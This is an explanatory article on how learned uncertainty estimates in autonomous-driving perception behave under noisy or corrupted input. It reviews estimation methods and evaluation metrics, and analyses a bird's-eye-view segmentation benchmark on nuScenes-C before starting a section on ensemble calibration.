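# How learned uncertainty estimates in self-driving cars hold up when the input is noisy

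## Uncertainty estimates, input noise and what it means for an estimate to be robust

A self-driving car uses neural networks to find the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around it and to predict where they will go. Many of these networks can also estimate how wrong their results may be, for example by giving a probability that an object is a cyclist, or a standard deviation in metres for its position. The part of a network that produces this estimate, or the method engineers apply to the network to get it, is a *learned uncertainty estimator*. A second, separately trained model that predicts how large the first model's error is, or whether it has failed, is an *error estimator*, or failure monitor. The car can act on either kind of estimate by slowing down, leaving more room or handing control to a backup system.

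These estimates matter most when the input is poor. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) gives snow on the sensors and night-time camera images as examples. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) describes the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Kendall and Gal suggest that a high uncertainty on that output might have allowed a better decision.

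*Input noise* here means any disturbance of what a network receives, such as pixel noise, fog, a lost camera or a wrong position in an object's track. The noise also reaches the uncertainty estimator, which uses the same damaged input as the prediction. Experiments are needed to show whether the resulting estimate is still usable, and the answer depends a good deal on what the estimate is used for.

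### From the sensors to the plan

The traditional design is a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) feed a detector, which outputs a list of objects for each frame, each with a class and a bounding box. A segmentation network may also assign a class, such as road or pavement, to every pixel. The *tracker* links detections of the same object over time into a path. It can also give each position a *covariance*, a matrix that describes the size, shape and direction of the uncertainty. The *forecaster* then predicts the future paths of road users from their tracked past. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) describes the forecaster's usual input as a series of positions at fixed intervals, often with velocity, acceleration and heading, and sometimes with a map.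 Some forecasters output one path per road user, others a set of paths with a confidence for each. The planner uses these forecasts to choose the car's own path.

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* that errors build up along such a chain, which helps explain why developers have turned to networks that map sensor data directly to driving actions. For example, if a detector places a car 0.5 m too far forward in a single frame, and frames arrive ten times a second, the car appears to speed up by 5 m/s (18 km/h). Unless the tracker smooths out the jump, it passes this false increase in speed to the forecaster.

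Deployed systems no longer follow the modular scheme strictly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, semantic attributes and embeddings, which are learned vectors of numbers. A vision-language model, which uses general knowledge to interpret images, adds signals about rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A decoder uses both outputs to predict the behaviour of other road users and generate trajectories for the car, which a separate onboard layer then checks. Waymo trains the whole model at once but keeps the explicit list of objects, partly because it allows this kind of checking. What one stage passes to the next therefore still matters in practice, since a bare list of boxes omits any sign that a detection was doubtful, but an embedding may preserve some.

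*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that research rarely uses uncertainty estimates in planning or control and treats them mostly as a diagnostic. When a module does pass uncertainty on, it often sends a simplified diagnostic output, such as one number or a yes/no flag, instead of the full distribution or error map. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* that a planner that uses uncertainty from earlier stages may be sensitive to errors in that uncertainty.

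### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A distant car that returns only a few lidar points has an uncertain position however good the detector is, and more training data won't reduce that uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Feng and colleagues give the example of a type of object absent from the training set, for which more data would help. When Kendall and Gal segmented road images, aleatoric uncertainty was high at the edges of objects and far from the camera. In one image where the network failed to segment the footpath, only the epistemic uncertainty was high.

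Input noise can contribute to both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If the training images included fog, a network can learn that foggy regions produce larger errors, and fog then counts as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. If they did not, a foggy image is also unfamiliar, so epistemic uncertainty should rise as well. Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019) argue in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* that even a familiar scene should receive more epistemic uncertainty when the image is very noisy. The distinction matters for design because Kendall and Gal found that aleatoric uncertainty alone does not identify inputs from outside the training data.

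### How a network arrives at an estimate

**Softmax entropy.** A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_C$ for the $C$ classes. Their entropy, $H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes have equal probability. Entropy takes almost no computation, but its value can be badly misleading. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that an input far from the training data can receive a softmax probability close to 1. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reported that a classifier of handwritten digits, given pure random noise, assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. The same paper found that wrong answers tend to get lower probabilities than right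 ones, so a misleading score may still be useful for comparing predictions.

**A predicted variance.** For a continuous quantity such as a distance, the network can have a second output, the variance $\sigma^2$ of its error. Kendall and Gal train both outputs by minimising

$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2,$$

where $y$ is the true value and $\hat y$ the prediction. A large variance shrinks the first term and raises the second, so it pays only where errors really are large. Nobody has to label the uncertainty. The method needs a single pass through the network, though it learns only from the noise in its training data and can therefore miss noise of a new kind.

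**Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on afterwards, run the same input through the network several times and use the spread of the outputs as the epistemic uncertainty. Loquercio and colleagues explain that this can work because a network builds redundant representations of what it has often seen, so losing some units changes the output little on familiar inputs but more on rare ones. If the network also predicts a variance, the average of that variance over the passes gives the aleatoric uncertainty, which is added to the epistemic part to get the total. Feng and colleagues report that the method usually takes 10 to 50 passes, which they consider too slow for critical real-time systems.

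**Deep ensembles.** *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains several networks of the same design, five by default, from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. It averages their predicted distributions, so the result is wider when the networks disagree. Each network should also predict its own variance. In the paper's small regression test, the spread among networks that output only a single value was a poorer guide to the error. Memory use and computation grow in proportion to the number of networks.

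A single **evidential network** outputs an amount of evidence for each class in one pass, and the uncertainty falls as the total evidence grows. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the approach for classifiers. *probly* (2026) still lists the same uncertainty, under the name vacuity, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

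**Separately trained error estimators.** *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduces ConfidNet, a small network that reads the internal features of a trained classifier. It is trained to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, which is usually low when the classifier is wrong. This probability has to be predicted because the true class is unknown in operation. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveys many such monitors, along with others that look for contradictions between two cameras or between successive frames. A trained error estimator can also become less accurate when it meets noise that was absent from its own training data.

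### The measures

*Calibration* is agreement between stated uncertainty and observed error rates. If a detector assigns a probability of 0.8 to a thousand objects, about 800 of those labels should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_s$ by stated probability and averages the gap in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr|,$$

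where acc is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf the mean stated probability. Zero is perfect. A model can reach zero without being of any use, however. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, note that outputting the overall frequency of each class for every input gives perfect calibration and no information about any particular input.

*Error ranking* is how well an uncertainty score places wrong outputs above right ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every stated standard deviation drastically changes the calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged. AUROC can also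 make a monitor look better than it is when errors are rare, so many researchers also report AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are real errors, and recall is the share of errors that trigger an alarm. On handwritten digits, where 1.7% of answers were wrong, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 97% but an AUPR for errors of 48%.

AUPR can be misleading in comparisons of clean and noisy data. A random score gets an AUPR roughly equal to the error rate, so AUPR can rise simply because the model makes more mistakes. For example, in Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, the error rate rose from 5% on an easier image set to 21% on a harder one, and AUPR rose from 43% to 62% even though AUROC fell from 93% to 87%.

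*Coverage* is the share of true values that fall inside the region a model predicts. For a one-dimensional normal distribution, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the prediction. For a two-dimensional position on the road, the region is an ellipse defined by the covariance. Other work uses the word differently; in *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), coverage is the share of inputs that a system accepts after rejecting the most uncertain ones.

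Negative log-likelihood (NLL) judges the whole distribution. It is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to what actually happened, averaged over the test set, and lower is better. For a normal distribution it is

$$\mathrm{NLL}=\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi)+\log\sigma+\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A model minimises the expected negative log-likelihood only by predicting the true distribution. Ovadia and colleagues caution that this score can put too much weight on very improbable events, so a few confident errors may dominate the average.

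Forecasters have their own accuracy measures. Hagenus and colleagues define the average displacement error as the mean distance between predicted and true positions over all time steps, and the final displacement error as the distance at the last step. When a forecaster outputs several paths, minADE and minFDE are the errors for the path closest to the true one. Neither measure uses the probabilities attached to the paths, so a forecaster can score well while assigning a very low probability to its best path.

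### Three meanings of "robust"

A paper that calls a perception system robust to noise may mean one of three things:

- **Robust accuracy:** the task output, such as the segmentation or the forecast path, stays correct.
- **Robust calibration:** the output may get worse, but the stated uncertainty rises with the error.
- **Robust ranking:** the uncertainty signal still puts wrong outputs above right ones, whatever its level.

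*Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues for a definition that includes reliable confidence as well as accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues write that as the input degrades and accuracy falls, uncertainty should ideally rise to match, and calibration should stay as good as it was on clean data.

Suppose a model predicts the distance to a car along one axis, without bias, and estimates the standard deviation of its error as 0.5 m. On clean data, this estimate is correct. Input noise then raises the actual standard deviation to 1 m, but the estimate stays at 0.5 m.

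| Situation | True standard deviation | Stated standard deviation | Coverage of the 95% interval | Mean NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 95% | 0.73 |
| Noisy input, stated value unchanged | 1 m | 0.5 m | 67% | 2.23 |
| Noisy input, stated value correct | 1 m | 1 m | 95% | 1.42 |

The interval still reaches 0.98 m to each side, which is less than one true standard deviation. The car lies outside it about one time in three, instead of the expected one time in twenty. NLL rises from 0.73 to 2.23. The noise accounts for 0.69 of that rise, since even a model that correctly output a standard deviation of 1 m would score 1.42. The remaining 0.81 comes from understating the uncertainty. Overstating it raises NLL less. A model that outputs 1 m on clean data, where 0.5 m is correct, scores 1.04, which is 0.32 worse than the score for the correct value.

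Noise that lowers coverage can leave the ranking intact. If a model correctly states an uncertainty of 0.5 m for near cars and 1 m for far ones, and noise then doubles the true uncertainty for both, coverage drops to 67% in each group. Far cars still have the larger errors and still get the larger stated uncertainty. Conversely, a model could state one large uncertainty for every car, chosen so that 95% of all true distances fall inside the interval. Its overall coverage would be right, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because near and far cars get the same value.

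Experiments show the same separations. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) took segmentation networks trained on daytime images of European cities, mostly in good weather, and tested them on images with fog, rain, snow and darkness. Relative to the best result on the original data, segmentation error roughly doubled for recent networks and tripled for older ones, while calibration error rose about fortyfold for all of them. The fortyfold rise looks worse than it is because the starting value was very small. Still, the recent networks had gained hardly any robustness in calibration, although they were clearly ahead in robust accuracy.

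Calibration and ranking can also move in opposite directions. Mammen and colleagues added glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion to driving images and had five vision-language models answer questions about them. On one set of questions, glare slightly improved DriveFusionQA's accuracy, from 35.3% to 36.4%, and its ECE, from 23.8% to 22.0%, but its AUROC fell from 61.6% to 54.9%. Someone who checked only accuracy and ECE would have concluded that glare did no harm. Under lens occlusion, the accuracy of Nvidia's Alpamayo dropped from 50.0% to 43.6%, while its AUROC rose from 51.7% to 60.5%. In both cases, part of the divergence may come from the use of different signals, because Mammen and colleagues computed ECE from the model's confidence and AUROC from an uncertainty score that also measures how much the image contributed to the answer.

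Uncertainty estimates can still partly rank pixels by how likely they are to be wrong, even when the segmentation has mostly failed. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tested this with strong noise, blur and a fourfold loss of resolution. The Dice score, which measures overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 0.764 to 0.186, while the AUROC of the uncertainty ranking fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. The paper reports these as losses of 75% and 14%, but the second figure understates the decline because chance level for AUROC is 0.5, not zero. Measured from chance, the ranking lost about 42% of its value. It was also too imprecise to identify the few pixels that were still right when most were wrong.

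Uncertainty can also rise across the whole image without destroying the ranking. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) reports that on some unfamiliar datasets its model gave high uncertainty to most pixels, including pixels it had predicted correctly, and so scored poorly on a measure that depends on a fixed threshold. Per-pixel AUROC still stayed above 0.7 on those datasets and averaged 0.809 across all the unfamiliar ones.

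Whether an uncertainty estimate needs calibration, good ranking or both depends on its use. A planner that converts a standard deviation into a safety distance needs calibration. Someone choosing the worst hundred frames of a drive for inspection needs only ranking. An alarm with a fixed threshold needs both, because even with the frames ranked correctly, it will sound constantly if the uncertainty is too high on every frame and never sound if the uncertainty stays too low. Repair methods also differ in which property they improve. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant fitted on held-out data. Corbière and colleagues observe that this leaves the ranking of errors unchanged (strictly true with two classes, nearly so with more), and Ovadia and colleagues found that the calibration it achieves on clean images does not carry over to distorted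 ones.

### How researchers add the noise

The simplest test is *additive noise*, which means adding random values, usually from a normal distribution, to pixels, lidar points or tracked positions. The experimenter knows the exact size of the disturbance and can increase it step by step, so it is easy to check whether the stated uncertainty rises with it. Hagenus and colleagues list variants for forecasters, including noise on the heading angle, missing positions and objects that the tracker detects late. However, independent noise at every time step is a crude imitation of a real tracker's errors, which tend to persist from one frame to the next.

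A *corruption suite* is a fixed set of artificial disturbances, each at several severities, that researchers apply to a test set. Ovadia and colleagues used one with 16 types at five severities. Driving studies often use smaller sets. *CRUISE* (2026), for instance, tests a system that fuses several sensors under motion blur, over-exposure, under-exposure and lidar noise. It compares uncertainty methods under these four disturbances by average precision, a score for correct detections, and so measures robust accuracy. A method can win such a comparison even if its uncertainty is no better calibrated. Artificial fog only approximates real fog, which is why de Jorge and colleagues preferred photographs taken in bad weather. Researchers can't set the severity in real photographs, so de Jorge and colleagues had to rank their datasets by how far the accuracy of the older networks fell on each.

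A more realistic option for forecasters is to replace a dataset's labelled tracks with *real detector and tracker output*. This output contains naturally occurring errors, including lost objects and swapped identities, but the experimenter can no longer vary one kind of error while holding the others fixed. *Simulated perception errors*, introduced into the object list that a planner receives in a driving simulator, restore some of that control.

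## Segmentation from car cameras when images are corrupted or lost

Cameras show the road in perspective, but planning a path requires knowing where things are on the ground. Many driving systems combine images from cameras all around the car into a top-down map, called a bird's-eye view. A segmentation network then assigns a class, such as vehicle or road, to every cell of the map. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built the first benchmark of uncertainty estimates for this task in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation*. In one part of the benchmark, they gave three trained models corrupted or incomplete images. The benchmark extends a smaller study by Yang, Yu and colleagues, which used two datasets and two network architectures.

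### The benchmark

Yu and colleagues compared five estimators: softmax entropy, Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes, an ensemble of three networks, the energy score and an evidential network. They ran them on three architectures, which differ in how they transfer the content of the images to the map:

- **Lift-Splat-Shoot** predicts how far away each pixel is likely to be, spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight accordingly and collects the result on the map.
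- **Cross-View Transformer** uses attention, a mechanism that learns which parts of the images matter for each map cell, together with the known positions of the cameras.
- **Simple-BEV** makes no estimate of depth. It places a grid of 3D points over the map, projects each point into the images and reads off the features around that spot.

The data came from the driving simulator CARLA and two datasets of real recordings, nuScenes and Lyft. A CARLA map divides an area of 100 by 100 metres into 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide.

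Yu and colleagues used each estimator's aleatoric uncertainty for error ranking. They also tested whether its epistemic uncertainty was higher on kinds of objects absent from the training data, such as motorcycles in nuScenes. The energy and evidential models can be trained for this second test using substitute objects. For nuScenes, these were bicycles, which the models were trained to treat as unfamiliar.

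On clean nuScenes images, when the task was to find vehicles, most combinations reached an AUROC above 0.9 for error ranking, but AUPR never exceeded 0.34. Calibration error (ECE) was below 0.01 for every model, mostly because vehicles cover few cells and the networks correctly assign high confidence to the empty ground. When the task was to find the road, which fills much more of the map, ECE ranged from 0.016 to 0.057.

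Ensembles ranked errors well but needed three times the training. On Lift-Splat-Shoot, they took 147 ms per map, compared with about 55 ms for the energy and evidential models. Dropout took 457 ms, or about two maps a second.

### How an evidential network computes its uncertainty

An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities for each cell, while an evidential network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over all possible sets. With the two classes "vehicle" and "background", this distribution is a curve over vehicle probabilities from 0 to 1. A narrow curve means low uncertainty about the vehicle probability, and a flat one means that no value is favored over another.

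1. The network produces a raw score for each class $c$. A function called ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and the result is the *evidence* $e_c$ for that class.
2. Adding one gives the Dirichlet parameters, $\alpha_c=e_c+1$. Without any evidence all parameters equal one, and the distribution is flat.
3. The expected probability of a class is its share of the total, $\bar p_c=\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0=\sum_c\alpha_c$.
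4. The epistemic uncertainty is $C/\alpha_0$, where $C$ is the number of classes. Yu and colleagues call $\alpha_0$ the total evidence, although strictly it is the evidence plus $C$. The uncertainty therefore starts at 1 and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates.

For aleatoric uncertainty they take the negative of the highest expected probability, so a cell with a less certain winner gets a higher score. Four imaginary cells show how the two kinds of uncertainty separate:

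| Cell | Evidence (vehicle, background) | Dirichlet parameters | Expected probability of vehicle | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little evidence | 3, 0 | 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Much evidence | 79, 19 | 80, 20 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| No evidence | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Much conflicting evidence | 49, 49 | 50, 50 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The cell with little evidence and the cell with much evidence have the same expected probability, so softmax entropy would be the same for both. But their Dirichlet distributions are very different. The standard deviation of the vehicle probability is 0.16 with little evidence and 0.04 with much. The cell with much but conflicting evidence might lie at the blurred edge of a parked van. The training data would contain many similar cases, about half of them labeled as vehicle.

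The two measures are partly linked, because a cell with little evidence always gets fairly low confidence too. With total evidence of 3, for example, the expected probability of a class cannot exceed 4/5. If noise removed the evidence from most of the map, confidence would move towards 0.5 for both right and wrong cells, making them harder to rank.

### Why training produces too much evidence

The usual loss for evidential networks averages the ordinary classification loss over the Dirichlet distribution. For a cell whose true class is $c^*$, this gives

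$$L=\psi(\alpha_0)-\psi(\alpha_{c^*}),$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, a smooth function that grows roughly like the logarithm. The trouble is easy to see with two classes. Suppose the network has already put all its evidence on the correct class, so that the parameters are $(\alpha_1, 1)$. The loss then simplifies to $1/\alpha_1$. With evidence of 4 it is 0.2, and with evidence of 99 it is 0.01. It never reaches zero, so training keeps rewarding the network for adding evidence to an answer it already had right. Meanwhile the epistemic uncertainty falls from 0.33 to 0.02, although the network has learned nothing new about such cells.

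Yu and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the loss equals, up to a constant, the sum of two terms. One is the distance between the predicted Dirichlet distribution and a target with a single unit of evidence for the true class. The other is the entropy of the predicted distribution, which is low when the distribution is narrow. Minimising the sum therefore makes the distribution narrower than the target. Developers often add a regularising term that favours a wider distribution, and the standard evidential model in the benchmark has one.

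The authors' alternative borrows from focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that a classifier already gets right with high confidence. They multiply the classification loss by $(1-p_{c^*})^\gamma$ before averaging it over the Dirichlet distribution:

$$L_{\text{focal}}=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\left[-(1-p_{c^*})^{\gamma}\log p_{c^*}\right].$$

Setting $\gamma=0$ restores the usual loss. With $\gamma=1$ and the same two-class cell, the incentive to add evidence for the right class is 54% as strong as under the usual loss when the evidence is 4, and 4% as strong when it is 99. For cells that the network still gets wrong, the focal loss can give a stronger incentive than the usual loss. In the paper's example, with $\gamma=1$ and a true-class parameter of 5, it does so below an expected probability of about 0.4. This weighting suits a map on which easy background cells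 vastly outnumber vehicles. The incentive to add evidence becomes small but does not vanish, so the focal loss reduces the overconfidence without removing its cause.

The full model has two more components. One multiplies the loss by $1+\xi C/\alpha_0$, where $\xi$ is a constant, to give cells with little evidence more weight in training. The other pulls the evidence on the substitute objects towards zero. With both components in place, replacing the usual loss with the focal loss raised the AUROC for error ranking from 0.842 to 0.911 on clean nuScenes images with Lift-Splat-Shoot. This was still below the 0.951 of the energy model trained with focal loss.

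### The energy score

The energy score needs no change to the network's design. It uses the raw class scores $l_c$ that the network computes just before the softmax:

$$E=-T\log\sum_c e^{l_c/T},$$

where $T$ is a constant. A high energy is a sign of an unfamiliar input. The softmax depends only on the differences between the scores and so discards their overall level, which the energy keeps. For example, the scores (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give a softmax probability of 0.88 for the first class. With $T=1$ their energies are −2.1 and −12.1, so the cell with the lower scores counts as much less familiar.

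Yu and colleagues use the energy score only to find unfamiliar objects. It has no separate measure of aleatoric uncertainty, so they rank errors by the highest softmax probability instead. The "energy model" in their error-ranking results is therefore an ordinary softmax classifier that was also trained on the substitute objects. This matters for the results on corrupted images, where it often beats the evidential models.

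### The corruptions in nuScenes-C

For the noise test, Yu and colleagues used nuScenes-C, a corruption suite that Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*. It applies eight corruptions, each at three severities, to the nuScenes validation images, producing 866,736 images. Four imitate conditions outside the car: excess brightness, darkness, fog and snow. Motion blur and colour quantisation, which reduces the number of bits per colour, imitate faults in the images.

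The other two corruptions remove whole images. "Camera crash" drops two, four or five of the six cameras. "Frame lost" drops frames at random with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6, so on average it removes the same share of images as "Camera crash" at each severity. Xie and colleagues found that networks which use a long history of frames keep more of their accuracy under corruption. The networks in the uncertainty benchmark take only the current set of images as input, so they cannot use earlier frames to fill a gap.

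Xie and colleagues chose the severity levels so that the corruptions would not destroy performance completely, and "hard" fog may not be as hard as "hard" snow. *RoboBEV* (2023), which introduced the suite, also cautions that its eight corruptions cannot cover everything a car may meet on the road.

### Error ranking on corrupted images

Yu and colleagues trained the energy model, the standard evidential model and their own evidential model on clean images only, using the Cross-View Transformer architecture and bicycles as substitute objects. They then tested all three on corrupted images. The results cover seven corruptions at three severities, for a total of 21 settings. Darkness is not included, an unfortunate omission given how much driving happens at night.

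The AUROC for error ranking on clean images and under six of the corruptions at the highest severity was as follows:

| Input | Energy model (softmax confidence) | Standard evidential model | Authors' evidential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.955 | 0.919 | 0.934 |
| Excess brightness | 0.887 | 0.792 | 0.862 |
| Fog | 0.878 | 0.851 | 0.890 |
| Colour quantisation | 0.866 | 0.775 | 0.831 |
| Motion blur | 0.864 | 0.772 | 0.867 |
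| Snow | 0.826 | 0.580 | 0.754 |
| Frame lost | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.826 |

Every score is lower than on clean images. In severe snow, the standard evidential model loses about 81% of its ranking ability, measured from chance, which leaves it close to useless. On the same measure, the paper's proposed model loses 41% and the energy model 28%. The evidential model's result is disappointing because evidential networks should in principle respond to unfamiliar input, and snow is unfamiliar to a network trained on clean images. Snow may reduce the evidence across the whole map, which would push right and wrong cells towards the same confidence, but this is a conjecture.

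The ranking of the models changes when frames are lost. The proposed model keeps an AUROC of 0.826, while the energy model, which was best in snow, drops to 0.728. Choosing an estimator from the snow results would mean picking plain softmax confidence, which is the weaker option when cameras fail. The proposed model and the standard evidential model have the same architecture and use the same substitute objects, so the gap of 0.17 between them under frame loss probably comes from the changes to the loss function. The models differ much less when only two of the six cameras are missing, with an AUROC of 0.863 for the energy model, 0.823 for the standard evidential model and 0.878 for the proposed model.

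The paper's text and table disagree on how often Yu and colleagues' model had the highest AUROC for error ranking. The text says 14 of the 21 settings, but in the table the model leads in seven and ties in one, and the energy model leads in the other 13. Some of these leads are too small to matter, such as 0.900 against 0.898 under moderate motion blur. When Yu and colleagues trained their model three times from different random starts, it averaged 0.944 on clean images, compared with 0.934 in the main results, so a difference of about 0.01 could easily be luck. The leads in severe snow and severe frame loss are seven to ten times as large.

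Yu and colleagues conclude that colour quantisation and motion blur do the least damage, and snow and camera crashes the most. This roughly holds for the energy model at the lowest severity. At the highest, however, the model was slightly worse at ranking errors under colour quantisation and motion blur than under fog or excess brightness, and frame loss degraded its performance far more than snow did. Increasing the severity of fog had surprisingly little effect on the standard evidential model, whose AUROC was 0.857 at the lowest severity and 0.851 at the highest.

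Weather seems to do much less harm when the training data include it. The benchmark's CARLA recordings cycle through ten weather settings in both training and testing. With Lift-Splat-Shoot, the authors' model had an AUROC of 0.950 at a clear noon and 0.963 in moderate midday rain. These figures should be treated with some caution because several of the ten settings have almost identical results, down to the third decimal, which suggests a copying error. They also come from a simulator and a different architecture. Still, they are what one would expect from a network trained on rainy scenes.

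### Precision when errors become more common

The AUPR for error ranking also fell. In severe snow, it dropped from 0.321 to 0.158 for the energy model, from 0.313 to 0.063 for the standard evidential model, and from 0.321 to 0.137 for the proposed model. Under severe frame loss, it dropped to 0.112 for the energy model and 0.074 for the standard evidential model, but only to 0.280 for the proposed model.

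AUPR tends to rise with the error rate, even when the uncertainty estimates rank wrong cells above right ones no better than before. For example, if 2% of a map's 40,000 cells are wrong, an alarm that catches half of the wrong cells and also flags 2% of the right ones will flag 400 wrong cells and 784 right ones, a precision of 34%. If noise doubles the error rate to 4% while the ranking stays equally good, the same alarm flags 800 wrong cells and 768 right ones, and its precision rises to 51%. So if AUPR falls when errors become more common, the ranking must have worsened by more than enough to cancel this effect.

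The argument assumes that errors became more common, which is likely but not certain in sparse segmentation. A network that stops marking vehicles altogether misses every real one but also makes no false detections, so the share of wrong cells may rise less than one would expect from such a useless map. The published table for nuScenes-C doesn't include the error rates needed to check this. However, AUROC does not depend on the error rate, and it fell in the same settings, so a real loss of ranking ability is the most plausible explanation.

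Which model is best depends on the metric. Yu and colleagues' model leads in 13 of the 21 settings by AUPR, but in only seven by AUROC. AUPR depends mostly on the cells with the highest uncertainty, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking. Yu and colleagues argue that AUPR is the better guide when people check the most suspicious cases by hand, which is reasonable for reviewing recorded drives. But nobody can do that checking while a car is on the road, and a safety monitor has to catch nearly all the errors, including those far down the ranking.

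For that purpose, a more useful figure is the share of correct cells that an alarm flags when it is set to catch 95% of the errors. On clean images this share was about 20% for all three models, already a lot of false alarms. In severe snow it rose to 55% for the energy model, 80% for the standard evidential model and 60% for the paper's own model. Under severe frame loss it was 72%, 79% and 57%, respectively. An alarm that flags more than half of the correct cells mainly indicates that the whole image is bad, and a much simpler check could detect a missing camera.

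### Unfamiliar objects

Finding unfamiliar objects is hard even on clean images. Motorcycles cover only about 0.02% of the map cells in the nuScenes test data, so a random score would have an AUPR of about 0.0002. Without substitute objects in training, no estimator got above about 0.001 on nuScenes. Ensembles and dropout were no better than chance and often worse, with AUROC values between 0.35 and 0.54. Ensembles ranked errors well on the same images, which suggests that disagreement among networks can help find errors without being a reliable general detector of the unknown.

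Training with bicycles as substitutes for unfamiliar objects helped a great deal in detecting motorcycles. With Cross-View Transformer, the proposed model reached an AUROC of 0.928 and an AUPR of 0.269 for motorcycles, compared with 0.921 and 0.212 for the standard evidential model and 0.860 and 0.024 for the energy model. Part of this success depends on how similar bicycles and motorcycles are. When the unfamiliar objects were barriers and the substitutes were traffic cones, movable objects and motorcycles, the proposed model's AUPR dropped to 0.153.

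Corruption undid much of the gain. In severe snow, AUROC for finding motorcycles fell to 0.676 for the proposed model and 0.604 for the standard evidential model, while the energy model kept 0.792. Under severe frame loss, the standard evidential model was best with 0.674, the proposed model had 0.559, and the energy model was at chance with 0.499. Yet the proposed model was the best of the three at ranking errors when frames were missing. It ranks errors by its expected probabilities and finds motorcycles by its total evidence, and noise can damage one of these outputs far more than the other.

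Some of the loss is unavoidable. If five of six frames are missing, most motorcycles are out of view, and no estimator can single them out. At best, it could assign high uncertainty to the whole area that the missing cameras would have covered. That would help rank ordinary errors, since many of them lie in that area, but it would not separate a motorcycle from the empty road beside it.

Transferring uncertainty from the camera image to the top-down map can also lose information, even when the image isn't corrupted. Yu and colleagues trained an evidential network to segment CARLA camera images that contained unfamiliar animals, and its epistemic uncertainty detected the animals with an average AUPR of 47%. When they projected the same uncertainty values onto the map using the simulator's exact geometry, AUPR fell to 7%. They suggest that the uncertain region in the image is often larger than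 the animal, and that perspective stretches the excess over many map cells. An estimate that works well in the image can therefore be a poor guide to which part of the road is uncertain, which is what the planner needs to know.

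## Calibration of ensembles on degraded road images and lidar scans

Ensembles ranked errors well on clean bird's-eye-view maps, but Yu and colleagues left them out of their test on corrupted images. In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025) compared an ensemble with a mixture of experts on corrupted images from A2D2, Audi's dataset of driving scenes. The mixture contains the same networks as the ensemble but weights them according to the image.

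### How disagreement becomes a score

The two networks, or experts, have the same design but different training data. One learned from 6,132 images of city streets and the other from 6,132 images of highways. The ensemble gives both equal weight when it averages their class probabilities. In the mixture, a small extra network called the gate reads the experts' internal features and sets a weight $w_e$ for each expert, so the probability of class $c$ becomes

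$$p_{\text{mix},c}=\sum_e w_e\,p_{e,c}.$$

Unlike in an ordinary deep ensemble, part of the disagreement therefore comes from the kind of road each expert knows.

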